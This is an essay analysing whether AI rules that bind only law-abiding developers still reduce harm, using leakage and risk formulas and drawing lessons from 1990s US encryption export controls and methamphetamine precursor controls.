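# What AI regulation is worth when it binds only law-abiding developers

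## The objection, and how to measure a rule that many ignore

Most laws on artificial intelligence (AI) apply to companies. They require a developer to test a model before release, report accidents, or build in safeguards, which are measures that stop a model from helping with harm, such as trained refusals, monitoring and account bans. A company with offices and a bank account in the country that passed the law will usually obey. It is a bound actor, meaning one that follows the rule because the law can reach it. A fraud ring, a foreign intelligence service or a hobbyist with a downloaded model may be an unbound actor, meaning one that ignores the rule or is outside its reach. A rule has partial compliance when some of the people able to cause the harm it targets obey it and others do not. This is always true of speed limits and tax codes, and of almost any rule on a technology that people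 can copy.

In AI, which actors a rule can bind depends heavily on how developers release their models. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable at a given time, mostly keep them closed, so the models run on the company's own servers, where staff can watch their use and cut off accounts. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, because its developer publishes its weights, the numbers that determine its outputs. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter signed by more than two hundred companies and other organisations that favour open release, concedes that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. For hacking skills it was four to seven months in July 2026, according to a British government estimate reported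 in Hedlin's *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026).

### What the objectors say

*Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use*, an essay in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, objects that compliant firms are overwhelmed by paperwork while reckless actors go around the rules. *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, also distinguishes tools from their users, and compares AI to a hammer. A person who kills with a hammer is guilty of murder, but legislatures don't respond by regulating how manufacturers make hammers. On this view, rules on building models burden small developers without changing a fraudster's liability.

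The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make a more careful case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They accept that people will misuse AI, but object that limits on what a company may release fall on toolmakers instead of on the people who do the damage, and cut off everyone who would have used the tool well. They also doubt that such limits can hold. Control of nuclear weapons was at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, and that requirement is very hard to get around. Uranium is a chokepoint, meaning a supplier, material or service that most routes to the harm must pass through. A precursor, a chemical used to make a drug, explosive or weapon, can be another. Kapoor and Narayanan see no physical equivalent in AI, where the core techniques are public knowledge, and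 they expect any attempt to keep dangerous abilities scarce to erode constantly. They estimate that the gap between frontier abilities and widely available ones is a few months at most, and that a government that wanted to maintain it would have to license releases and restrict open-weight models.

Others apply the objection to whole countries. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* opposes both a pause in development and a treaty modelled on the one against nuclear proliferation. There were five recognised nuclear states when that treaty began, and four more countries have since acquired the bomb. The article argues that a country already under cyberattack should not disarm alone.

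In *AI Regulation and the China Question* (2026), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein breaks the national version of the objection into steps: American rules slow American companies, China does not slow its own, and the rules therefore achieve nothing because "the same harms will arise". Sunstein thinks the last step fails for domestic harms. Nobody would have postponed the Clean Air Act until China passed one, since much of the smoke from American power stations harms Americans. The same reasoning applies to a rule against fraud or libel by AI companies operating in the United States. This reply works for domestic harms, but it has less force against a danger that any capable developer anywhere could create for everyone.

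The objectors prefer to punish harmful use, but a criminal whom rules on models cannot reach may be just as hard to find and prosecute after the crime. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published an argument that, for the most serious risks, rules on models and rules on uses may both regulate the wrong thing, and that a law should instead cover the large developers as organisations.

Several of these complaints are about cost or fairness, but a rule can be expensive and unfair and still prevent harm. The claim that it prevents no harm is separate, and whether it is true depends on a few quantities that we can write down.

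### Harms that come in large numbers

A volume harm is made of many small events, so that preventing half of them is worth about half. Scam messages are an example. For such harms a simple product gives the effect of a leaky rule:

net reduction = c × e × (1 − L)

Here c is the share of the harm that bound actors cause, e is the fraction of that share the rule removes, and L is the leakage, the fraction of the removed harm that reappears through unbound actors.

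In an invented case, scammers carry out 1,000 scams a year, 800 of them with the products of companies that obey the law, so c is 0.8. New safeguards block half of those 800, so e is 0.5. Scammers carry out 120 of the 400 blocked scams anyway by switching to a tool without safeguards, so L is 0.3. The rule therefore prevents 280 scams, or 28% of the total (0.8 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.3)).

The scammers in this example break the law throughout, but they count towards c because they depend on a company that obeys it, and the rule reaches them through that company. A rule on developers does not change a fraudster's liability, but it can change whether the fraudster gets any help. The hammer comparison misses this because a hammer manufacturer, unlike the company, cannot watch its product in use or withdraw it.

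Leakage can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Below 0, the rule also reduces harm from unbound actors, perhaps because they overestimate its reach or because the bound companies' new defences protect everybody. With L at −0.1, the invented rule would prevent 44% of the scams. At exactly 1, every scam the rule stops in one place turns up in another, so the total stays the same. Above 1, the total rises, by 8% when L is 1.2. That could happen if the rule pushed people towards a tool without safeguards that let them do more damage than they had planned, or if it weakened defenders. Sunstein raises the second possibility about measures against AI cyberattacks that also hold back AI for stopping them.

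The objection comes in different versions, which need different evidence. Someone who argues that criminals will change tools is claiming that L is close to 1. For this objection to hold, L has to be very close to 1, because a leakage of 0.9 still leaves a reduction of 4% with the other invented values unchanged. Someone who argues that dangerous people never used the obedient companies' products is claiming that c is small. If c is 0.1, even a perfect rule with no leakage removes only 10% of the harm. The value of c also falls as open-weight models improve and draw users away from closed ones, so a measurement from one year may overstate the rule's benefit in the next.

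### Harms that one actor can cause

The product formula suits scams and fits badly with an engineered epidemic. A single-event harm is so large that one actor who slips through can cause most of it. What matters then is the chance that anyone at all succeeds. If each of N capable actors has a probability p of causing the event in a given year, independently of the others, each fails to cause it with probability 1 − p, and all of them fail with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. The chance of at least one success is what remains:

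P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that p is one in ten thousand. With 1,000 capable actors, the yearly risk is about 9.5%. If a rule cuts their number to 200, it falls to about 2%. Over ten years, the chance of at least one catastrophe drops from about 63% to about 18%. So a single evader does not make the rule pointless, despite the common claim that it does. While p is small, the yearly risk is nearly proportional to the number of actors, so removing four-fifths of them removes almost four-fifths of the risk.

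That result depends on the actors being alike, and they probably aren't. A rule stops the casual and the careless first. Suppose the same 1,000 people are 800 dabblers, each with a yearly probability of 0.00002, and 200 determined actors, each with 0.00042. The average is still 0.0001, and the starting risk about 9.5%. Now the rule stops every dabbler and none of the others. The number of capable actors has again fallen from 1,000 to 200, but the yearly risk has fallen only to about 8.1%, and the risk over ten years is still about 57%. The number of people a rule has stopped is therefore a poor measure of its effect on a single-event harm, unless we also have some idea of who they were.

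The multiplication also assumes that attempts are independent. If one group publishes a working method, the probability rises for everyone at once, and the multiplication no longer holds. Rules can also lower p instead of N by making each attempt harder, which may affect determined actors whom no rule will remove from the count.

### Buying time

Some rules can only delay a capability's spread to people who ignore them, and the value of that delay depends on what defenders do with it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a new hacking ability appears in a closed frontier model and defenders need nine months to repair the systems it threatens. Each month in which attackers have the ability and defenders are not ready causes 10 units of damage. If attackers get the ability in month 3, six months of exposure cause 60 units of damage. If a rule holds it back until month 7, two months of exposure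 cause 20. The four-month delay prevents 40 units of damage, even though every attacker eventually gets the ability.

The saving disappears if the defenders start their nine months of repairs only when attacks begin. They are still exposed for nine months and lose 90 units, just later. Even if they start immediately, delay beyond month 9 adds nothing, at least for this one ability, because they have finished the repairs by then.

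The policy researcher Helen Toner calls this window the "adaptation buffer". Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* distinguishes rules aimed at the frontier from rules aimed at a fixed level of ability. Building the most advanced model of the day always takes enormous computing resources, so a government can keep track of the few organisations able to do it. A fixed ability, such as guiding a novice through making a known virus, gets cheaper every year. Toner writes that something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. To keep that ability scarce for good, a government would have to watch more and more people, and the rule would work less and less well. Toner does favour limited measures to delay wide availability, along with better forecasts of what is coming, since early warning lengthens the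 buffer by starting it sooner.

The time could be used to train power grid operators, build new defensive tools into common software before attackers get equivalent ones, or screen orders for synthetic DNA. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) call this work societal adaptation, which means reducing the harm expected from an ability that has spread to a given extent. Kapoor and Narayanan also want this work done, but call it resilience. They disagree with supporters of release limits mainly over whether a few months' delay justifies the restrictions. In the invented example, that delay is worth anywhere from 40 units to nothing. Toner, like Kapoor and Narayanan, also warns that the buffer can collapse. Toner imagines a new technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Kapoor and Narayanan imagine a breakthrough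 that makes training cheap, and warn that the damage would be worse if the government had relied on scarcity and neglected defence.

### Measuring what a rule did

Researchers can't observe any of these quantities directly. If scams fall after a law takes effect, they might have fallen anyway. The usual remedy is difference-in-differences, which compares the change where a rule took effect with the change where it did not. For example, two regions might each start with 1,000 scams. One adopts a rule and drops to 700, while the other does nothing and drops to 900. The second region's fall of 100 stands in for what would have happened in the first without the rule, so the rule's estimated effect is 300 minus 100, or 200 fewer scams.

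The subtraction is valid only if the two regions would have moved in parallel without the rule. *Confounding and Regression Adjustment in Difference-in-Differences* (2019) describes this assumption as untestable because nobody can observe how the region that adopted the rule would have changed without it. Researchers instead check whether the regions moved in parallel in earlier years. That check is suggestive at best, and *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) advises them to also report how likely it was to detect a real divergence and how much the result would change if the trends had not been quite parallel.

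Leakage can spoil the comparison group. Suppose that 80 of the 200 scams prevented in the first region moved to the second, which therefore ended the year at 980 instead of 900. The calculation now gives 300 minus 20, or 280 fewer scams, which is more than twice the true net effect of 120 across both regions. The estimate rose because the leaked scams made the comparison region worse. Butts (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers*, shows that in general a spillover onto the comparison group biases the estimate in the opposite direction. If the rule had also reduced scams in the second region, the same method would have understated its effect.

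The choice of comparison areas can determine whether an evaluation finds an effect. Butts revisits two evaluations of Empowerment Zones, a United States programme of incentives for businesses to locate in poor neighbourhoods. One team compared the zones with areas that had applied unsuccessfully, which were typically far away, and found a significant fall in poverty. Another compared them with areas within 1,000 feet of a zone and found no significant effect. Benefits that spilled over into the nearby areas could explain the difference.

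The solution is to use a comparison group that the rule did not affect, which economists call clean controls. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026) points out that a cautious researcher who excludes every place that might be affected has few left to compare, while a less cautious one keeps some that were affected. Butts's correction requires spillovers to fade out within some distance of the rule. Street crime may meet that condition, but spillovers from AI rules do not fade with geographic distance, because people can download a model from another continent. A researcher who studies AI rules may therefore have to compare types of harm, or users with different access to alternatives, instead of places.

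### Does blocked crime simply move?

Criminologists have tested the claim that L is close to 1, which they call displacement, for longer than anyone in AI policy. Their evidence comes largely from situational crime prevention, which uses measures such as better locks, redesigned stations and identity checks on cheques to make offences harder or riskier to commit, without trying to reform the offender. They call the opposite effect diffusion of benefits, meaning a fall in crime beyond the measure's target.

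In *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations that tested for either effect. Many included more than one test, for instance one for neighbouring streets and another for other kinds of offence. The table shows how often the evaluations found an effect, using figures from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*.

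| Where crime might have moved | Examinations | Displacement seen | Spillover benefit seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other places | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Other offences | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Other targets | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Other methods | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Other times | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

Displacement appeared in about a quarter of the examinations, and benefits spilled over about as often. In 13 studies with enough data to compare amounts, the amount of crime that moved elsewhere was on average smaller than the reduction the measure achieved. In the notation above, L was usually below 1 and sometimes below 0.

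The 26% is the share of examinations that found displacement, not the share of crime that moved, so it cannot be used as L. The threshold for a finding was also low. Two reviewers recorded whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing recommends using the results as a general guide. Displacement and spillover benefit balance only when the examinations of other places are included. In the remaining 300, displacement appears in 28% and spillover benefit in 17%. Someone who is refused by one chatbot and opens another is changing methods more than places, and only 49 examinations covered changes of method. Some displacement also goes unnoticed, because offenders may go to a jurisdiction that shares no data or turn to crimes that are hard to detect, among which the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing lists internet fraud.

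*Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2021) reports a much less encouraging result from Bogotá. The researchers and the city randomly assigned 1,919 streets to eight months of doubled police patrols, better municipal services, both or neither. The direct effects were modest, and crime moved to nearby streets, where the city had expected the benefits to spread. The researchers could rule out a total reduction in crime of more than 2%. Random assignment on this scale makes the study stronger evidence than most single evaluations. It tested patrols and street services, not locks or identity checks, but it shows that leakage can wipe out most of a gain.

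In Bogotá, property crime moved most readily, and violent crime perhaps did not move at all. One possible explanation, from an earlier version of the study by Blattman and colleagues, is that crimes with a sustained motive relocate, while crimes of passion, once deterred, may not happen. According to the policing guide, career criminals are likely to look for another opening and opportunists to give up, but even motivated offenders stay close to the places and techniques they know, and lose time learning new ones. When banks in New York and Los Angeles tightened security at cash machines in the early 1990s, crime at the machines fell, and evaluators found no sign that the robbers had turned to robbing banks, which takes different skills and carries a different risk. Someone refused by a closed AI model may next download an open one, and L will depend largely on how much skill and patience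 that takes.

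## Export controls on encryption

In the 1990s, decades before its June 2026 export order on the AI company Anthropic's models, the United States government restricted the export of encryption software. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Software companies wanted to build it into their products to protect customers' messages, files and payments. The government restricted its export because American intelligence agencies, which intercept foreign communications, wanted foreigners to go without it for as long as possible.

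The restrictions bound American companies but not foreign software companies, governments with their own cryptographers, or anyone abroad who downloaded a free program. The government wanted to prevent hostile states, terrorists and criminals from sending messages it could not read. None of them would apply for an American export licence, so the government could affect their encryption only through the companies whose software they might use.

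### How the controls worked

Until the end of 1996, American law treated most encryption as a munition. A company needed a licence from the State Department to sell it abroad. The department took advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, courts could not review the decision to class a product as a munition, and the department did not have to consider whether foreigners could already buy something similar elsewhere. Inside the United States, companies could sell encryption of any strength.

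The government loosened the rules in steps. In 1992 it agreed with the Software Publishers Association, a trade body, to exempt mass-market software with 40-bit keys. The Commerce Department took over control of these products, reviewed each one once, and then generally let the company export it freely. Companies could, however, export encryption of any strength in products made only for banking or money transactions.

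The more bits an encryption key has, the more work it takes to guess. Each bit is a 0 or a 1, so each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys while adding almost no work for the user. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. A 56-bit key, the length used in the US government's Data Encryption Standard (DES), has 65,536 times as many, or about 72 quadrillion. An eavesdropper can try the keys one by one, and on average will find the right one after trying half of them.

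A National Research Council committee of lawyers, computer scientists and former intelligence officials later looked for the reasoning behind the 40-bit limit. The committee reported in *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) that it had found no specific analysis and thought the number was most likely a political compromise.

In late 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department. As Denning (1997) explains in *Encryption Policy and Market Trends*, an interim rule let companies export products with 56-bit keys for two years if they committed to developing key recovery, in which someone keeps a spare key that the police can obtain with a court order. Each licence lasted six months, and the government would renew it only if the company met agreed milestones. Products that already had key recovery could be exported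 with keys of any length.

The government dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products in 1998. On 14 January 2000 it issued rules that let companies export encryption of any key length to non-government customers in every country except seven it considered supporters of terrorism. Companies still had to submit their products for a technical review, but the controls no longer kept strong encryption out of ordinary software.

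### How quickly people broke short keys

Many outside observers assumed that the NSA could break any encryption it allowed to be exported. From 1995, students and volunteers showed that they could break exportable encryption too.

| Date | Key length | Who broke it, and with what | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 1995 | 40 bits | A French researcher, with about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers | 8 days |
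| January 1996 | 40 bits | An American undergraduate, with one $83,000 graphics computer | 8 days |
| Early 1997 | 40 bits | A Berkeley student, with 250 computers | 3.5 hours |
| Early 1997 | 48 bits | A Swiss student, with over 3,500 computers on the internet | 13 days |
| By mid-1998 | 56 bits | Volunteers, with tens of thousands of computers | 39 days |
| July 1998 | 56 bits | The Electronic Frontier Foundation, with one purpose-built machine | 56 hours |

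The National Research Council describes the first two demonstrations, and Denning describes the next two. The 39-day record comes from *Cracking DES*, by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that built its machine to prove that DES was no longer safe. EFF says the machine cost less than $250,000 and tried 88 billion keys a second. EFF (1999) reports that in January 1999 the machine, working with a worldwide network of volunteers, found another 56-bit key in under 23 hours.

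At 88 billion keys a second, EFF's machine could have tried every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds, but trying every 128-bit key would have taken it more than 100 billion billion years. Only a narrow range of key lengths was breakable by a rich intelligence agency but not by a student, and that range moved upwards every year as computers improved. Denning reports an NSA estimate that a $30 million supercomputer would need more than a year to find a 56-bit key. A year later, EFF's machine found one in under three days, for less than a hundredth of the price.

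A fixed limit on key length therefore became more harmful to the people who complied with it. In 1992, a foreign company that bought American software with a 40-bit key was exposing its secrets mainly to governments. By 1997, it was exposing them to anyone with access to a university's computers. As buyers came to understand this, they had more reason to look for a supplier outside the United States.

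### Whether the controls slowed the spread

The National Research Council's committee, which interviewed senior officials, describes the aim of the controls as delaying the spread of strong encryption. Intelligence officials accepted that in the long run they would be able to read less. A second purpose was to let officials learn in detail how products worked and influence their design, since any American company that wanted to export had to show its product to the government first.

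On the delay, the committee concluded that the controls had had a "nontrivial impact", based on three facts. The controls had clearly limited foreign sales of American products with encryption. Very few foreign companies sold ordinary software, such as word processors or e-mail programs, with built-in encryption, and a joint study by the Commerce Department and the NSA had found no foreign general-purpose program of this kind. American companies accounted for more than half of world sales of information technology.

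A determined foreigner could easily find strong encryption in 1996. The committee thought hundreds of thousands of people probably had the skill to download it. But a separate program was less convenient than encryption built into software people already used, and people used it less. Companies, which bought most business software, were unlikely to trust a program without a reputable vendor. For customers like these, leakage was probably well below 1, because many people who could not get strong encryption in their usual software did without it.

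Export controls on American products could do nothing about the most important targets. Major powers used their own ciphers, and the committee wrote that some foreign targets already had encryption that was unbreakable for all practical purposes. Users with more money and more at stake, such as large corporations and rich governments, were generally more likely to develop their own encryption, so the controls worked best against less capable users.

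Supporters of the controls pointed out that a significant fraction of the traffic intercepted around the world was still unencrypted. The committee was not convinced that the controls explained this, because Americans also used little encryption, though no law stopped them. Denning cites an estimate that in 1995, 17% of American companies used encryption to keep information confidential. In December 1996, only a tenth of publicly visible websites offered encrypted connections. The committee thought that the export controls and a lack of interest in security had probably both contributed, but could not say how much each mattered.

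The United States would have been a poor comparison group for a difference-in-differences study meant to separate the two, because the controls weakened American products at home too. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, offered a 40-bit version for download and sold a stronger one in shops. Most Americans took the download because it was easier. Microsoft shipped Windows NT worldwide with a 40-bit module that American customers could replace, though many would not bother. About half of American vendors' sales were abroad, and selling and supporting two versions was expensive, so companies tended to make one version weak enough to export. Comparing the American and foreign markets would have missed the weakening at home and made the controls look less effective than they were.

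The FBI told the committee that the controls may well have slowed sales of encryption inside the United States. A slowdown would have helped police, who also wanted to read suspects' files. The export rules did not openly claim this benefit, and it did not last long. According to Denning, the FBI's computer forensics team found encryption in 2% of its 350 cases in 1994 (about seven) and in 5 to 6% of its 500 cases in 1996 (25 to 30). Encryption was still rare in these cases, but its use was growing quickly while the controls were in force.

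### Foreign products and foreign customers

Critics tried to show that the controls were pointless by counting foreign encryption products. Trusted Information Systems, an American company, kept a running survey that had found 656 products from 29 countries by December 1997. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) raised the count to 805 from 35 countries. At least 167 of them used algorithms that allowed longer keys than DES. The researchers found the 149 new products in three weeks, mostly by searching the web, so there were probably many more.

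Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry-backed coalition that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the 1999 survey, and two of the survey's five authors worked for a security software company. The funding is a reason to be careful about the conclusion that critics drew from the survey's list of products, but not to doubt that the products existed, since the survey lists them with their makers. A later survey by other researchers described the 1999 survey as having shown that the controls did nothing to reduce the availability of encryption abroad. A count of products can't establish that, because it doesn't include the number of users or the number of products that would have existed without the controls.

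The National Research Council's committee read the brochures and manuals of a sample of foreign encryption products and found that many of the products were insecure. One British program accepted a key of a single character. The committee did not think that stand-alone American encryption programs were better on average, and Hoffman and colleagues, who had bought and downloaded a number of foreign products, judged foreign and American products to be about equal. Even popular American software was often easy to break. Denning quotes the founder of a data recovery company who said it could recover 80 to 85% of the data locked by large-scale commercial software. Counting every program that advertised encryption would therefore overstate how much traffic intelligence agencies could no longer read.

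The 1996 and 1999 findings can both be right. In 1996 foreign companies had not yet filled the gap the controls left in the market, but by 1999 some had. The best documented is Brokat, a German company founded in 1994. In a 1998 report quoted by Hoffman and colleagues, a US government advisory panel said Brokat held half of the European internet banking market. Brokat had entered that market by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. The panel included industry members and chose Brokat as a warning, so the company should not be taken as typical.

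Brokat's success also shows how the controls could reduce American companies' sales without helping the intelligence agencies much. The government had already accepted strong encryption for banks, but only in products made solely for banking, and a customer's web browser was a general-purpose product. Brokat and other European companies sold software that added 128-bit encryption to a weak American browser. They advertised the difference, and a British company called the exported American tools "crippled". Encryption brought in at most a tenth of Brokat's revenue, and the rest came from other software and services, so American companies probably lost business well beyond encryption.

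By 2016 governments were debating a different rule, which would have forced companies to build in a way for police to read encrypted data. Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016), in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, repeated the count to test whether criminals could avoid such a rule. They found 865 products from 55 countries. Of these products, 546 came from outside the United States, and 44% of the foreign ones were free. They concluded that anyone who wanted to evade an American or British law could easily switch to a foreign product. They accepted that the law would catch criminals who were too careless or lazy to switch, but argued that the police would catch those people anyway because they make other mistakes.

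This is the claim that leakage is close to 1 for the people who matter. Schneier and colleagues had good evidence that alternatives existed, but they did not measure how many criminals used them. Evidence from 1996 suggests that many people stay with whatever their software already offers. Switching was much easier by 2016, when a user could install a foreign messaging program in a minute, so it is hard to say how far the older finding still applies.

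The 2016 survey also found that suppliers could move outside a country's jurisdiction. Silent Circle, which sold encrypted communications, moved its headquarters from the United States to Switzerland in 2014. That year the anonymous developers of TrueCrypt, a disk encryption program, abandoned it. Its source code was public, and other programmers continued it in versions from France, Germany and Tanzania. A strict enough rule may therefore reduce the share of products that come from the companies it binds.

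### PGP and the right to publish code

Some of the encryption software that spread abroad was written by Americans who gave it away. Philip Zimmermann wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program for encrypting e-mail, and somebody else posted it to an internet discussion group. Zimmermann told users not to take it out of the country, but foreigners could easily copy it. The government's criminal investigation of Zimmermann became known in 1993 and ended in January 1996 without charges. By then PGP was one of the most widely used programs for secure e-mail.

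According to the National Research Council, the number of users explained the investigation. Two copies of a good encryption program abroad would not threaten national security, but 20 million might. On this reasoning, the harm depended on how much traffic was unreadable, and the government could tolerate some copies getting abroad as long as most people did not encrypt. But the law did not mention the number of users, so officials had to treat one person's free program as an arms export, which made the rule look absurd.

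The State Department let people export a textbook, *Applied Cryptography*, with its programs printed in it, but not a floppy disk containing the same programs. Cryptographers objected that terrorists could type in the programs themselves. The committee found some logic in the decision, since typing takes work and introduces errors, and the controls relied on many small obstacles instead of one large one. It still concluded that the controls appeared "manifestly ridiculous" when pushed to such extremes.

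In February 1995 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish an encryption program. His lawyers argued that a licence requirement for source code, the form in which programmers write and read software, was a restraint on speech that the First Amendment forbids. In 1996 a district court agreed and ruled against the State Department's licensing scheme. After the Commerce Department took over the controls, the same court held that department's rules unconstitutional too. A federal appeals court upheld the second ruling two to one in May 1999, but withdrew its opinion in September to rehear the case. The export rules of January 2000 were issued before it could. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Commerce Department reportedly told Bernstein in February 2000 that he could post the code on his website.

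The courts disagreed. A judge in Washington had dismissed a similar challenge over the *Applied Cryptography* disk in 1996. In April 2000 another appeals court held that source code is protected speech, but left open whether national security could justify restricting it. The appeals court in Bernstein's case never settled whether the old controls were lawful, because the government changed them first. But after 2000, a regulator that tried to stop individuals from publishing code had to expect a constitutional challenge it might lose.

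### What the controls cost people who obeyed them

Companies complained mostly about lost sales. The National Research Council's committee could not estimate the affected market more precisely than between a few hundred million dollars and tens of billions of dollars a year. Both figures were market sizes, not measured losses. The committee also thought the idea of a lost sale was vague, since a foreign customer who avoided American suppliers might have done so because of the price.

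Export controls also weakened security. The committee heard of a break-in at a large multinational's customer support office in China, where Chinese nationals apparently copied paper documents and computer files. Encrypting the files would have limited the damage, but the export rules made it hard to install encryption there because a Chinese company owned the site.

The longest-lasting harm came from the way companies complied. In the 1990s, the engineers who designed the protocols for encrypted connections between browsers and websites included "export-grade" modes with deliberately short keys to satisfy the export rules. These modes limited public keys to 512 bits, which is weaker than it sounds because an attacker can use mathematical shortcuts instead of trying every key. The restrictions ended in 2000, but many website operators left the old modes switched on so that old software could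 still connect. In 2015 and 2016, researchers published three attacks, named FREAK, Logjam and DROWN, that used the old modes against modern connections.

A browser and a website start an encrypted connection by exchanging messages to agree on a method. In FREAK and Logjam, an attacker between them alters these messages so that the website uses a short, export-grade key, and a flaw leads the browser to accept it. The attacker then breaks the key and can read or change the data sent afterwards. DROWN uses a protocol from 1995, which many servers still supported, to attack connections that use a newer protocol but are protected by the same key.

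*Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) reports a March 2015 internet scan in which Logjam affected 8.4% of the 539,000 sites with encrypted connections among the million most popular domains. After a week of preparatory computing for each of the two most common settings, the researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute. Adrian's talk *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* gives larger shares for the other two attacks, FREAK and DROWN. When FREAK became public, 36.7% of web servers with certificates that browsers trusted still supported the weak keys it needed. DROWN exposed 33% of all encrypted web servers, and 22% of those with trusted certificates.

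These figures count vulnerable servers, not victims. FREAK also needed a vulnerable browser, which not everyone had. Most operators fixed their servers quickly, and the vulnerable share fell from 36.7% to 6.5% within a week of the FREAK announcement. DROWN took longer to fix, and 28% of encrypted web servers were still exposed almost four weeks later. Adrian argues that FREAK would not have existed if the government had lifted the regulations before engineers designed the protocol. This seems right, although the companies and website operators that kept the weak modes for 15 years after the rules changed share the blame. The people at risk included Americans using up-to-date software, whose encryption the controls were never intended to weaken.

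### What the delay bought

American intelligence agencies benefited most, because they could read some foreign traffic for longer than they otherwise would have. The extra traffic probably came from businesses, smaller governments and individuals who used whatever encryption came with their American software. Because a short key is equally weak against everyone, other countries' spies also benefited, as did any criminals who could break a 40-bit key.

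The length of the delay is unknown. It was shorter than the eight years between the 40-bit exemption of 1992 and the general liberalisation of 2000, because few people wanted encryption for much of that time, and towards the end foreign companies were already supplying those who did. The National Research Council believed that widespread use was inevitable in the long run, because controls could slow the spread of products but could not contain knowledge. It did not estimate how long the delay would be.

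Delay is worth more if someone uses the time to prepare. The government's main preparation was key recovery, which meant persuading companies to build spare keys into their products. It tried this for most of the 1990s, then largely stopped making exports conditional on it. It announced an FBI-run technical centre to help police deal with encryption only in 1998. The NSA may have used the time better. Adrian and colleagues argue that leaked documents about the agency's attacks on private corporate networks are consistent with it having broken a much stronger, 1024-bit form of key exchange, though the documents do not prove it.

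To work out how much harm the controls prevented, we would need to know what share of valuable intelligence targets relied on American mass-market software, and how many of them switched when they couldn't get strong encryption in it. Neither figure is public. The best indirect evidence comes from the 1996 committee, where thirteen of the sixteen members had security clearances. Those thirteen considered the secret details unnecessary for the main policy arguments, and the committee recommended relaxing the controls gradually without abolishing them. People with access to the secret evidence therefore thought the controls still did some good, but not enough to justify keeping them as they were.

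## Controls on the chemicals used to make illegal drugs

Illegal drug laboratories use up their ingredients and have to keep buying them, unlike users of an encryption program, who could copy it for free. The laboratories often buy these ingredients, called precursors, from legal companies that also supply makers of medicines and industrial products, so governments regulate those companies. Illegal drug makers will never apply for a licence, but rules that bind their suppliers can still leave them short of precursors. Governments take the same approach to the precursors of explosives and chemical weapons.

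### How a rule on suppliers reaches drug makers

Most research on these controls concerns methamphetamine, an addictive stimulant. In the United States in the 1990s and 2000s, its critical precursors were ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, which are also used in cold medicines. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013) explain in the working paper *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* that production of both chemicals is concentrated because it requires a complex, large-scale industrial process. This makes the manufacturers and their wholesalers a chokepoint in the supply.

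A US law that took effect in 1989 required companies that made, imported, exported or distributed listed chemicals used to make illegal drugs to keep sales records, let officials inspect them, and report losses and suspicious orders. Companies also had to give at least 15 days' notice of large imports and exports, and officials could stop a shipment or disqualify a customer.

Giommoni (2024) explains in *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets* that a drug maker who loses a supplier can quit, change chemicals or methods, or turn to smuggling and theft. The alternatives take time to set up, so output should fall for a while, raising prices and leading users to buy less. Dealers often dilute a scarce drug instead of charging more for it, so researchers track purity as well as price.

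Leakage depends on how easily drug makers can replace what the regulated companies sold them. According to Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, American methamphetamine makers switched after each new law to a source that was still unregulated. The first law covered ephedrine in bulk powder but not in tablets. A 1993 law restricted ephedrine tablets, and laws of 1996 and 2000 tightened the limits on other medicines but exempted blister packs.

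### The methamphetamine shortage of 1995

In 1995 the authorities closed a company that was diverting precursors to methamphetamine laboratories, and restrictions on ephedrine tablets took effect that August. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, measured what happened to the drug and its users.

| Measure | Change | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Back to its original level within 4 months |
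| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Near its earlier level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell 50% | Near their earlier level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related treatment admissions | Fell 35% | Near their earlier level within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell 50% | Near their earlier level within 18 months |

Methamphetamine use among people under arrest also fell, by 55%. The shortage benefited users' health but did not clearly reduce property or violent crime. Some researchers and many police agencies had suggested that methamphetamine causes both kinds of crime, and the shortage was severe enough to be a good test of that idea.

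Dobkin and Nicosia mainly compared the market before and after the action, so something else could have caused the change. But Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray (2025) note in their systematic review, *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?*, that hospital admissions for marijuana, heroin and cocaine did not change at the same time. A general change in policing or health care would probably have affected those admissions too.

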